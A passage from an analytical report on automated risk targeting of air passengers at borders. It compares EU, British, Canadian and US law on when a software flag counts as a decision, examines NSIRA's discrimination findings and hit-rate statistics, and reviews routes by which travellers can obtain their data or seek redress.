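Germany also publishes the age of its patterns. In October 2025 it had 83 in use, the oldest for almost four years, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). The federal police had 53 of them, customs 27 and the federal criminal police three. Pattern cases fell by about a third, from 6,831 in 2024 to 4,615 in 2025, although passenger numbers rose by 15 per cent. Analysts may have tightened the patterns, but the published figures don't explain the drop.

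In the United States, DHS publishes an inventory of its AI systems. One of them, Passenger Targeting and Vetting, picks out passengers for extra scrutiny and feeds its results into the Automated Targeting System. Just Security complains that CBP states in its entries only that it has identified and reduced the risks, and that the details may be too sensitive to release. According to FedScoop (2026), DHS posted an updated inventory with more about risk management in July 2026, months after the deadline. Earlier inventories were also incomplete. Lawfare reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public list showed 23.

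Canada's border agency has agreed to keep better records of how it selects passengers. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency also asked the border agency to collect data on a comparison group, and the government agreed. But in its published response, the government describes general work on data and discrimination and does not specifically promise to record the results of random searches.

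An auditor with access to an agency's files should request:

- every traveller's score or rule matches at a fixed time before arrival, including those of people the system did not flag
- each version of the model, rules and threshold, with the dates when it was in use
- the time each reviewer opened and closed a file, the databases they consulted, and their reason for passing on or dropping the flag
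- the number of flags and reviewers on each shift
- every referral and search, who ordered it, what prompted it, how thorough it was and what officers found
- the results of random searches, both of unflagged travellers and of people whose flags officers had dropped, with proof that a computer made the selection
- violations that came to light later among people whom the agency had cleared

Some of these records may be hard to recover. NSIRA found that Canadian officers had to record "all information" about their activities in notebooks, but their procedures did not specify which stages of targeting to document. For nine of the 12 scenarios NSIRA examined, the agency could not find at least one of the documents it had cited as evidence.

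Privacy rules can also remove the evidence. In 2025 the German system automatically deleted more than 585 million passenger records because they had reached a six-month limit. This protects travellers, but after six months an auditor could no longer compare people on either side of a threshold. The agency could keep a separate table of each traveller's score, the officers' decisions and the result of any search, without names or booking details.

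## When does the law treat the flag as the decision?

In the early 2000s, Spanish authorities refused visas and entry to two Algerian men because Germany had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, a database that European border authorities share. The alerts gave no reasons. Both men had Spanish wives, so they had a right to enter unless they posed a serious threat, and the Spanish authorities had not checked whether they did. According to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2006 that Spain had broken EU law. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, had argued that refusing people automatically because of an alert delegated the decision to whoever had entered the alert.

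Those alerts were watchlist matches and involved no prediction, but a risk flag raises the same problem. The EU, Britain, Canada and the United States differ on when a flag counts as a decision rather than an aid to one, so the same flag can have different legal consequences in each.

### Europe's duty to review every match

The EU's PNR Directive requires two human checks. Under Article 6, staff of the Passenger Information Unit must review each automatic match individually, "by non-automated means", before passing it on. Under Article 7, the police and other authorities that receive it must not take a decision that harms someone's legal position, or significantly affects them, "only by reason of" automated processing. Neither article sets how thorough the review must be, so an officer who glances at a traveller's file and clicks "approve" has arguably reviewed it by non-automated means.

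The Court began to fill this gap in July 2017 with Opinion 1/15, on a draft agreement for sending European booking data to Canada. It found that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted. The Court reasoned that some of the software's results will always be wrong because it works with unverified data and preset criteria. It therefore required that the criteria be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and that a person re-examine each match before Canada took any measure against a passenger.

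In June 2022 the Court of Justice (CJEU) applied this reasoning to the PNR Directive, in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found at least five out of six people identified by the software to be incorrect matches. Even if reviewers wrongly rejected some of those matches, the Court was right that the software alone was a poor basis for action.

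The Court therefore relied heavily on the reviewers. Each unit must give them clear, objective criteria, so that different reviewers treat the same file the same way, and must keep records of their reviews. The authorities that receive a match must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's result. The unit must not pass on a match if the reviewer finds nothing that could justify a "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious crime.

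Reasonable suspicion could be a demanding standard. If the Portuguese unit passed on Ana's name merely because she fitted a rule with a 3 per cent hit rate, it would be passing on someone who was very probably innocent. The Court gave no minimum probability, but a reviewer would have a much stronger basis for suspicion with a further fact, such as evidence that the card used to buy her ticket had also paid for a convicted courier's.

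The Court also limited the rules themselves. According to a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), the directive does not explain how units may establish targeting rules or where the data behind them may come from. The Court required criteria that consider circumstances in a traveller's favour as well as against them. For example, a rule that flags late bookings paid for with another person's card might exclude cases where the cardholder shares the passenger's surname.

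It also allowed the software to compare bookings only with databases on people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. Public authorities must manage these databases or, for EU or international databases, use them to fight terrorism and serious crime. An EU unit therefore could not run every passenger's booking through a purchased social media database. The restriction applies to automated comparison, so it does not by itself stop a reviewer from looking up a flagged traveller's posts.

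In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula welcome the judgment but find gaps in it: the Court did not specify how many false positives would make a system disproportionate, or address the low base rate, although that issue came up at the hearing. They also doubt that officials can engage seriously with thousands of false matches.

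The point about base rates is the hardest to answer. Careful review and a reasonable-suspicion requirement limit the harm to innocent people, but neither makes the software better at finding the guilty.

### May a European unit use a learned model?

The PNR Directive allows units to process bookings against "pre-determined" criteria. The Court concluded that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the criteria's weights, without human intervention or review. It added that because artificial intelligence is opaque, it might be impossible to find out why a program had flagged someone, which could prevent that person from challenging the flag effectively in court.

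Thönnes and Vavoula call the extent of the ban "debatable". The model described earlier gives a weight of 0.8 to booking within a week and 1.1 to payment by someone else. If an official approves those weights and they stay fixed until the next review, the model is lawful on a narrow reading of the judgment, because people set the criteria in advance and a reviewer can see exactly why Ana scored 1.6 per cent. If the software instead retrained itself every night and raised the weight for late bookings to 1.4 without anyone checking, it would be unlawful on any reading.

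Article 6 supports the narrow reading because it lets units analyse old booking data to update their criteria or create new ones. A computer could do that analysis and propose a pattern for an official to adopt or reject.

Supporters of a wider ban can point to the Court's concern about opacity. A fixed model that combines thousands of decision trees is as "pre-determined" as a simple one, but a reviewer may be unable to tell why it flagged a particular traveller. The Court also told states not to rely on assessment methods that the directive does not expressly mention, and the directive mentions databases and criteria but not scores.

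A fixed, explainable model probably remains lawful, because the Court defined the forbidden systems by their ability to change without review. A fixed but opaque model is harder to defend, since nobody could review its matches as the Court requires. Approving a model also has to involve some thought, because an official who signs off new weights every morning without reading them contributes no more than one who approves flags without reading them.

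### When others rely on the score

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

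Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this protection if the law treated only the lender as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

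The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it. Biltgen explains that three conditions were met: a calculated probability could count as a decision, everyone agreed that SCHUFA had produced it automatically, and a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

A border flag can work in much the same way. In the EU, the Passenger Information Unit processes the data and another authority acts on the result. EU law doesn't cover Canada, but the process there is better documented. A frontline officer in Canada must refer anyone with a target and cannot see the booking behind it, which puts the officer in a similar position to the bank. If the unit then says it made no decision, Ana faces the same gap as OQ.

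One technical objection is that the GDPR does not govern this work. Kuşkonmaz explains that the GDPR covers the airline's transfer of the booking, but that the Law Enforcement Directive, a separate law for police data, applies once the unit has the data. The directive's Article 11 contains a similar ban on solely automated decisions, so a court could extend the SCHUFA reasoning to it. The GDPR would apply directly if the purpose were border control, so SCHUFA is more clearly relevant to a score that immigration officers use to decide whom to question about their right to enter.

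Human review is a more serious objection to treating the flag as the decision. No one examined SCHUFA's score before it reached the bank, whereas staff must review an EU match before the police receive it. In Germany, staff passed on only 41 per cent of cases in 2025, so it is hard to argue that the software decided the outcome. The effect on the traveller may also be too small for the flag to count as a decision. Five minutes of questions about a brother's credit card is much less serious than being refused a loan, though a long detention or a refusal of entry may well be serious enough.

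SCHUFA therefore offers little help to a traveller whose flag a reviewer might well have rejected. It helps much more when reviewers approve nearly every flag. Even then, an agency could try to defend itself by showing that its officers would have searched the same travellers without the flags.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess the security, irregular migration or health risk that a person entering the EU poses. Some systems that profile people while detecting crime are also high-risk. The Act exempts certain tools that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals, so an agency could not avoid the high-risk classification by describing a traveller's score as preparation for an officer's decision.

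The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements may not cover the targeting rules that most European passenger information units are known to use. The Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A model trained on past searches is therefore covered, but a hand-written pattern that flags passengers with the same traits probably is not, even though travellers might notice no difference.

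The Act also bans AI systems that predict, solely from a profile or an assessment of someone's personality, whether that person will commit a crime. A smuggling score calculated only from Ana's booking might come close to violating this ban. The agency could reply that it was looking for a crime already in progress and that officers added facts of their own. The preamble also allows customs tools that use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are, provided that they don't profile individuals. A score for one passenger would be harder to fit within that exception than a warning about a flight.

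The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, watch for automation bias and override or stop it. The agency must assign this work to people with suitable training and the authority to intervene. These conditions are sensible, but the Act sets no minimum time per file, so an agency could train its staff well and then give them 1.2 minutes for each flag. The Act also does not require a trial with invented passengers to see whether reviewers catch mistakes.

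Biltgen's 2024 speech gave 2 August 2026 as the date when most of the Act would apply. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including border risk assessment. The Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems they were already using comply. The ban on predicting crime solely from profiles has applied since February 2025.

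### Britain asks whether the human involvement was meaningful

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rules on automated decisions that the country had inherited from the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling. The test is the same for general personal data and police data, so it does not change if the Border Force is looking for drugs rather than checking Ana's right to enter.

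The Act is clearer than the PNR Directive that a token signature isn't enough. It doesn't specify what a meaningful review involves, but ministers can do so in regulations. The Home Office's one-click tool for immigration cases would be a good test. A court would need to know what the official had looked at before clicking and whether they felt free to disagree.

Failing the British test has milder consequences than breaching the European ban. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Police and other law enforcement bodies can skip these steps where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a person must then promptly reconsider the decision and be meaningfully involved in doing so. A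 wrongly flagged passenger might therefore get a human review only after the search.

### Canada covers tools that only assist

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, so it largely avoids the question of whether a flag is itself the decision. It lists rules-based systems alongside machine learning. The CBSA's Traveller Compliance Indicator leaves the referral to the officer, but it easily fits this definition because it helps the officer decide whom to refer.

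Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, and publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The lower levels allow full automation, and the directive does not treat a human signature as always sufficient.

The CBSA could still argue that the directive does not cover referrals to secondary inspection, because it concerns administrative decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and a referral might be only a step towards one. However, the directive also covers assessments related to such decisions, which weakens that argument. As adopted, it applied only to systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020, so some older targeting software may fall outside it. The directive is government policy, not a statute, so a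 breach does not automatically make a search unlawful.

### American officers often need no reason

In the United States, a court may never have to ask whether the software or the officer decided on a search, because officers need no reason for an ordinary border search. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that the police need a warrant or at least some suspicion. Under the border search exception, officers may search an arriving traveller's luggage without either. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Ramsey* (1977) that border searches are reasonable simply because they take place at the border. If an officer in Newark opens Ana's suitcase because of a flag, the government does not have to show that the flag was accurate.

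Officers need suspicion for more intrusive searches and detentions. In *United States v. Montoya de Hernandez* (1985), customs officers held a woman arriving from Bogotá for about 16 hours because they believed she had swallowed drugs. The Supreme Court ruled that they needed reasonable suspicion to detain her for longer than a routine inspection, and that they had it. Lower courts have generally required reasonable suspicion for strip searches too.

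Courts disagree about forensic searches, in which officers use equipment to copy or analyse the contents of a phone or computer. Federal appeals courts covering California and Virginia have required reasonable suspicion, but the one covering Florida has not. In 2023 a trial judge in New York held that officers generally need a warrant to search a phone. CBP's 2018 device policy narrows the difference in practice by requiring either reasonable suspicion or a national security concern for forensic searches everywhere.

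Two Supreme Court cases about drug courier profiles, both involving passengers on domestic flights, suggest that whether a score could supply the suspicion would depend on the facts behind it. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), an agent stopped a man who had arrived early in the morning from Fort Lauderdale without checked luggage and kept looking back at his companion. The Court ruled that these traits would describe "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), officers knew that a man had paid $2,100 in cash for his tickets, seemed to be using a false name and had flown from Honolulu to Miami for only 48 hours. The Court upheld the stop and added that such facts keep their value as evidence even if they also appear in a profile.

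A score is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself, but the facts behind it may count. If Ana's score is 3 per cent, most people like her are innocent, as in *Reid*. A higher score would not settle the matter either, because the Supreme Court has avoided defining suspicion as a percentage. An officer can at least describe the traits behind a flag to a judge, unless the model is opaque and shows the officer only a number.

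In *United States v. Cotterman* (2013), border officers received a database alert about a man's old convictions for sex offences against children. The appeals court found reasonable suspicion for the search of his laptop based on the alert and other facts, including his frequent travel, his electronic equipment and the laptop's password-protected files.

The border exception also lets officers gather those other facts. They can question Ana and open her bag because of a flag, without any suspicion, and then use a false answer or a hidden compartment to justify a more intrusive search. A judge would consider whether the answer or the compartment was suspicious enough, and might never examine the flag.

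### The American "principal basis" test

The main federal test of how much an agency relies on AI is a policy of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). AI is high-impact under the policy if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train staff and offer a consistent appeal process, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

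An output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one. An agency that states that a flag is "not the sole basis" for a search has therefore passed the European test, but it has not shown whether the flag was a principal basis, which is the American test. According to the DHS inventory, an officer reviews every NexisXplore result and considers other evidence. But the officer might consider ten pieces of evidence and still search Ana mainly because of the software's result.

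The agency also decides for itself whether its system meets the test. When DHS revised its AI inventory in July 2026, CBP reclassified a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and removed what it had written about managing the risks. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that this might be the most troubling entry, because CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it".

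DHS did justify another downgrade, for the Consular Consolidated Database, which officers use when screening visa applications. It stated that the outputs were not a principal basis for any decision and the tool worked as an advanced search function. Outsiders can at least question that claim, because a search tool could still be the principal basis for a refusal if it returned the decisive record.

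Not every change made the inventory less useful. DHS reclassified the screening tool Answer Engine as high-impact and described how it managed the risks, though it listed an appeal process as not applicable. It also retired Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Hurricane Score, which had rated from one to five how likely people in immigration proceedings were to evade the authorities. None of the changes FedScoop describes concerned air passenger targeting.

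The inventory provides some check on the department, since critics could spot CBP's deletions by comparing the July version with January's. But it gives agencies an incentive to lower a tool's rating, because they then have to explain less about it. This happened with CBP's mobile identity tool, although outsiders most need an explanation when a tool is downgraded. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

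### Four tests at two ports

In the previous section's invented example, officers search 475 of 500 flagged travellers in port A and 200 in port B. Applying the tests to both ports shows how much the tests differ. The results in the table are based on the assumption that a search affects people enough to count legally and that each rule covers the software.

| Test | Where it applies | Port A | Port B | If the test is met |
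|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole basis | PNR Directive; Britain has a similar test | Only if human review is a formality | No | The EU bans the decision; Britain usually requires safeguards |
| Draws strongly | GDPR, after SCHUFA | Probably, if nobody reviews the flag before officers receive it | Unlikely | Banned unless an exception applies |
| Principal basis | US federal AI policy | Very likely | Possibly | Testing, monitoring, training and appeals |
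| Assists | Canadian directive | Yes | Yes | Published impact assessment; at higher levels, a human decision |

The sole-basis ban has the strictest consequences but is the easiest to avoid, because an agency can escape it by adding a reviewer who sometimes disagrees. To escape the Canadian directive, the agency would have to stop using the tool to help officers decide. Canada's broad definition suits border flags better because it applies without anyone having to prove how much an officer relied on the software. But an impact assessment protects Ana from a bad flag only if someone acts on its findings.

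None of the four tests measures whether the human improves the decision. Port B's officers would clearly avoid the sole-basis ban even if they chose their 200 travellers at random.

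## Who bears the wrong flags, and can they contest them?

A targeting rule can single out a nationality without naming it. If an analyst flags everyone who booked through a travel agency in one country's capital, most of them will be citizens of that country. Canadian law forbids discrimination by national or ethnic origin, age or sex even at the border, so NSIRA checked which fields in the airline's data reveal these traits.

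| Protected ground | Fields that state it | Fields that may point to it |
|---|---|---|
| National or ethnic origin | Citizenship | Country that issued the passport, itinerary, telephone number, address, travel agency |
| Sex | Gender | None |
| Age | Date of birth | None |

The CBSA had tried to keep its scenarios from depending mainly on such fields, but some still did. In those, the supposedly behavioural traits were either tied to a country or so broad that they excluded hardly anyone. NSIRA gives travelling on a passport as an example of a broad trait.

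Each national security scenario seemed to describe a distinct threat when read alone, but together the scenarios focused disproportionately on certain nationalities and sexes. Suppose that eight of ten scenarios apply only to men from one country. An innocent man from that country could match any of those eight whenever he flies, while most other passengers could match only the other two. The CBSA reviewed each scenario regularly, but NSIRA could not tell whether it regularly reviewed the scenarios' combined effect.

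The public version of the review omits the scenarios themselves but includes a note from one file. According to the note, the scenario's description should mention a country, to reassure the privacy commissioner that the CBSA was not using ethnicity. NSIRA found no substantive change to the traits in the scenario.

### When is a distinction justified?

Treating protected groups differently can be lawful. Under the Canadian Human Rights Act, the first question is whether a distinction based on a protected ground harms the people it affects. NSIRA concluded that targeting could cause such harm. Officials search a traveller's records and may share them abroad, and secondary inspection takes between eight minutes and two and a half hours.

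The agency must then show that the distinction serves its purpose, that it adopted the distinction in good faith, and that it could not avoid it without undue hardship. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has a similar test, under which the distinction must be a reasonable limit on equality.

NSIRA therefore examined the evidence for the 12 scenarios whose hit rates it reviewed. It wanted recent, reliable information that connected each trait to the suspected offence and came from enough cases. It treated fewer than 10 cases as too few and more than 300 as enough, but set no standard for numbers in between.

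| Question about the evidence | Scenarios that passed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Is it objective and credible? | 9 |
| Does it relate to the suspected offence? | 8 |
| Does it explain the choice of every trait? | 1 |
| Does it come from a representative number of cases? | 1 |

The CBSA often had good evidence that a threat existed, but much less evidence that people with the chosen traits posed it. One file relied on speculation in a newspaper opinion piece. NSIRA concluded that 11 of the 12 scenarios lacked adequate justification, which created a risk of discrimination. It did not find that discrimination had occurred, because it would have needed more data on who was affected and how.

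The government accepted all five of NSIRA's recommendations, but it also said in its published response that it was "satisfied that justification for triaging and targeting practices exist" and that the CBSA could document it better. The CBSA may have good reasons that nobody wrote down, but it could not produce them for a reviewer with access to secret files, so a traveller has little reason to accept the government's assurance.

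### Canada's missing data

The Canada Border Services Agency acknowledged in its 2022 evaluation that its data could neither prove nor disprove a claim of racial discrimination. Officers may record a traveller's perceived race after a search, but the agency has no such record for other travellers. Its evaluators used citizenship as a rough substitute for race, which cannot show whether officers treat Black and white Canadians differently.

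They could not compare targets by sex either, because targets usually omit it. This gap is serious because some scenarios select by sex. NSIRA cites CBSA records from 2017 that describe Canada as the only one of five allied countries to use gender in targeting.

Even the hit rates are unreliable. The Canada Border Services Agency records examinations in one system and seizures, penalties and arrests in another, and the two are not properly linked. If officers examine ten people and catch two, the hit rate should be 20 per cent. But if both have goods seized, pay a penalty and are arrested, the agency could count six results and report 60 per cent. The agency found rates above 100 per cent for some small groups, which could make those travellers seem far more dangerous than they are.

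The evaluation offers some reassurance, because on flights from one unnamed country each citizenship's share of contraband targets roughly matched its share of passengers. However, 71 of 633 complaints from air travellers were about unfair or disrespectful treatment based on race or origin. In a survey, 162 of the 227 frontline staff who had seen a colleague discriminate thought race was at least part of the reason. Only 20 per cent of frontline staff answered the survey, so these figures cannot show how common discrimination is.

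### Searches before modern targeting

Supporters of automated selection argue that it is fairer than leaving the choice to officers. GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000) covers about 102,000 personal searches at American airports in fiscal years 1997 and 1998, when officers relied mainly on experience and judgement. Roughly 140 million passengers arrived in that time, so Customs searched about one in 1,400.

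| Most intrusive search | Share of searched passengers | Contraband found |
|---|---|---|
| Frisk or pat-down | 95% | 3% |
| Strip search | 4% | 23% |
| X-ray | 1% | 31% |

The clearest racial disparity involved X-rays. Among women who were US citizens, Black women were nine times as likely as white women to be X-rayed after a frisk in fiscal year 1998, but the X-rays were less than half as likely to find contraband on them.

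By contrast, inspectors were more likely to strip-search white men, white women and Black women than Black men or Hispanic passengers, but less likely to find contraband on those three groups. If bias explains this, it was not always against minorities.

GAO had data only on people who had undergone a personal search, so it could compare how often different groups went from a frisk to an X-ray. It could not determine whether inspectors had frisked too many Black women.

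Customs then tightened its rules, including those on supervisors' approval. In the first half of fiscal year 2000, it carried out fewer than half as many of the more invasive searches as a year earlier, according to Customs data quoted in *Report Says Customs Targeted Black Women for Drug Searches* (2000), a campaign newsletter. The same data show that seizures from invasive searches rose by 18 per cent. If both figures cover the same kinds of search, seizures per search more than doubled. The new rules may not explain the whole increase, but it suggests that an automated system should have to outperform well-supervised officers, not just the officers of 1998.

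### Why hit rates can mislead

GAO's comparison is a form of outcome test. The idea is that if officers find contraband less often when they search one group, they are probably searching its members on weaker evidence. But the test can suggest unequal treatment even when an agency treats everyone alike.

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 travellers. Each traveller's score is their true probability of carrying contraband, and officers search everyone who scores at least 5 per cent. Everyone not shown in the table scores below that.

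| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers who score 6% | 100 | 400 |
| Travellers who score 20% | 100 | 100 |
| Searched | 200 | 500 |
| Violators found | 26 | 44 |
| Hit rate | 13% | 8.8% |

The outcome test suggests discrimination against group B, although both groups face the same threshold. Group B's hit rate is lower only because more of its members are just above the threshold. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The hit rate is an average over everyone searched, but discrimination depends on how officers treat people at the margin.

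The test can also miss discrimination. If officers spare 300 of the 400 people in group B who score 6 per cent, they will search 200 people from each group and find 26 violators in each, a hit rate of 13 per cent for both. Yet they will search everyone in group A who scores 6 per cent and only a quarter of those in group B with the same score.

Differences in risk could therefore explain some of GAO's X-ray results, but they would have to be unusual. Black women would have to be nine times as likely to reach the level of suspicion that justified an X-ray, while those who reached it were, on average, less than half as likely to carry contraband. A lower threshold for Black women is a simpler explanation, though the figures don't prove it.

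### The threshold test

Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel developed the threshold test in 2017 to deal with this problem. It estimates how much suspicion officers require before they search someone from each group. If p is the probability that a person has contraband and t is the threshold for that person's group, then

search rate = share of the group with p ≥ t

hit rate = average p among those with p ≥ t

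Lowering the threshold t raises the search rate and reduces the hit rate. If the whole group becomes riskier, the search rate also rises, but the hit rate need not fall. Considering both rates therefore helps to distinguish a lower threshold from a difference in risk.

A group's search rate and hit rate in one place are not enough to determine the threshold officers apply to it, because the group's average risk and the spread of its risk are also unknown. Simoiu and her colleagues combined data from many police departments and assumed that risk varied between groups and departments in a regular way. They then estimated the risks and thresholds that best reproduced the observed search and hit rates. In 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that officers applied lower search thresholds to Black and Hispanic drivers than to white drivers, and that the outcome test sometimes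 gave misleading results.

A border agency could run the same test with airports in place of police departments. It would need counts of travellers, searches and finds for each group at each airport, but the CBSA lacks usable figures for race. The result would also depend on the model's assumptions about how risk is spread.

An agency that keeps risk scores can use a more direct method and compare search rates for people with the same score. This works only if the scores are equally accurate for every group. If years of heavy searching have inflated group B's scores, a 5 per cent score might mean a true risk of 5 per cent in group A but 2 per cent in group B. The agency should therefore compare hit rates among people just above the threshold, where both groups should have about the same rate.

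### Equal thresholds and unequal burdens

A fair threshold can still cause more innocent people to be searched in one group than in another. In the example, officers search 174 innocent people from group A and 456 from group B. An innocent member of group B is about 2.6 times as likely to be searched, even though officers treat people with the same risk alike.

The agency could narrow this gap by raising the threshold for group B, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Better statistics cannot settle the choice between these two ideas of fairness. More informative data would help with both, because the agency could use it to identify which of the 400 people who score 6 per cent are harmless.

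Officers can provide some of that information, but they can also make the disparity worse. The next table shows how many innocent people they would search if they dropped different shares of the false flags.

| Share of innocent people released, A and B | Innocent people searched in A | Innocent people searched in B |
|---|---|---|
| None in either group | 174 | 456 |
| 20% and 70% | 139 | 137 |
| 60% and 20% | 70 | 365 |

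In the second row, officers might have found that many people in group B booked late because an employer sent them abroad at short notice. In the third, they might believe group A's explanations more readily. In both cases a manager would see officers using their judgement, but would need results for each group to know what effect their judgement had.

The Canadian evidence described earlier gives some reason to worry about the third case. Contraband targets from the national centre followed passenger numbers more closely than frontline officers' own referrals did. This is not a clean comparison of software with people, because officers had chosen some of the centre's targets by hand. Still, the evidence suggests that an agency should check both the rule and how officers use it.

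### What can Ana find out?

An officer in Newark can send Ana to secondary inspection without telling her that software flagged her. She may have read a general notice such as the Government of the Netherlands' *Air passenger travel information*, which explains that the authorities use passenger data to detect serious crime and illegal migration. Everyone gets the same notice, so she can't learn from it whether she was flagged or why.

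What she could do about the flag depends on the reason for it.

| Reason for the flag | What could clear her |
|---|---|
| She shares a name with a wanted woman | Proof of identity |
| Her file contains a flight she never took | A correction to the file |
| Her booking fits a targeting rule | A challenge to the rule |
| A model gives her a high score | A challenge to the model |

The first two are errors about Ana, but in the last two, every fact in her file may be correct. She did book four days ahead and her brother did pay, so a right to correct inaccurate data would not help her.

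Dutch law gives travellers more access to their data than most countries' laws do. According to Pi-NL's *Jaarrapportage Functionaris Gegevensbescherming Passagiersinformatie-eenheid Nederland 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Dutch passenger unit's data protection officer, people can ask in writing to see their data and should get an answer within six weeks. They can also have inaccurate data corrected and unlawfully processed data deleted. Only 35 people asked for access in 2025, and two of them also requested deletion. The unit extended the deadline four times, as the law allows, and answered every request due that year on time.

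The officer also warned that the unit's identity checks might be too weak to stop it sending someone's travel history to an impostor. Asking for more proof of identity would reduce that risk but make access harder for genuine applicants.

Lighthouse Reports' *Computer says no fly* recounts how Frank van der Linde, a Dutch activist, obtained his passenger name records after a long campaign of information requests. They included flights he had never taken and omitted some he had. A model looking for unusual journeys could treat a false flight as real. Access to the records let van der Linde identify the mistakes, because he knew where he had been. A reviewer with only the file might have had no reason to doubt it.

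The booking data would not have shown him how a model used it. The chief data scientist at Travizory, a Swiss company that sells passenger risk software, told Lighthouse Reports that its algorithms were "black boxes" and that how they reached a decision was "kind of a mystery". An agency that bought such a system might be unable to explain a flag even to a judge with full security clearance.

### Redress in the United States

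Travellers who have repeated trouble at US airports or borders, whether American or foreign, can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). They describe what happened and send proof of identity, and DHS passes the complaint to the agencies concerned. Each applicant gets a redress number to add to future bookings, which helps the government tell them apart from someone on a watchlist.

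This remedy suits mistaken identity, but it does much less for someone who fits a rule. DHS generally neither confirms nor denies that an applicant is on a watchlist. After a federal court ruled against the old procedure in 2014, the government began telling US citizens and permanent residents who had been denied boarding whether they were on the No Fly List, and sometimes summarising the reasons. That change doesn't help Ana, who is not a US citizen or permanent resident and was not denied boarding.

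Travellers can separately ask for the booking data that CBP holds, but DHS exempts its targeting analysis from disclosure. Ana might therefore learn that the government knows about her brother's credit card without learning that the card led to the search.

### When officers can't correct the record

In Britain, even border staff who recognised an error had trouble getting it corrected. The errors were in Helios, a border information system that the Home Office introduced on 2 October 2024. Helios matches travellers with existing records and does not predict what they will do, so its errors were factual and should be the easiest kind to fix.

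A dedicated team had corrected such errors in real time under the old system. With Helios, only the organisation that owned the original record could change it, and the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to report mistakes. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify which record needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them.

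The ICO reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026, according to its *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. The ICO says a temporary reporting system started on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the authorities had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

These figures show that the problem was large and that reports from the border were useful once someone could act on them. They don't show what share of all Helios records were wrong, because staff reported only the problems they noticed. The ICO's summary states that inaccurate data led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks, while the detailed findings say only that it could have. Either way, a traveller who proved her identity on one trip could have faced the same false match on the next.

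A reprimand is also a mild sanction. It publicly records the failure, but it does not compensate anyone who missed a connection.

### How much secrecy is necessary?

Agencies have good reasons to hide some details. Smugglers who knew a rule could change their bookings to avoid it. Telling someone they are on a watchlist could alert them to an investigation, and explaining a flag might expose an informant or a foreign partner's intelligence. Even hit rates by nationality could help traffickers choose couriers.

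Those reasons do not justify hiding everything. A smuggler would gain little from knowing how many random searches an agency carried out, how often reviewers dropped flags, or how many complaints led to a correction. Disclosing in general terms whether a flag came from a name match or a booking pattern would not reveal the exact rule, although agencies might need to delay this disclosure in sensitive cases.

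Independent audit is one compromise, because an auditor can inspect a rule without publishing it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and NSIRA both did this and found weaknesses that no passenger could have discovered. But Ana cannot learn from an audit of 12 scenarios whether one of them flagged her, and NSIRA can only recommend changes.

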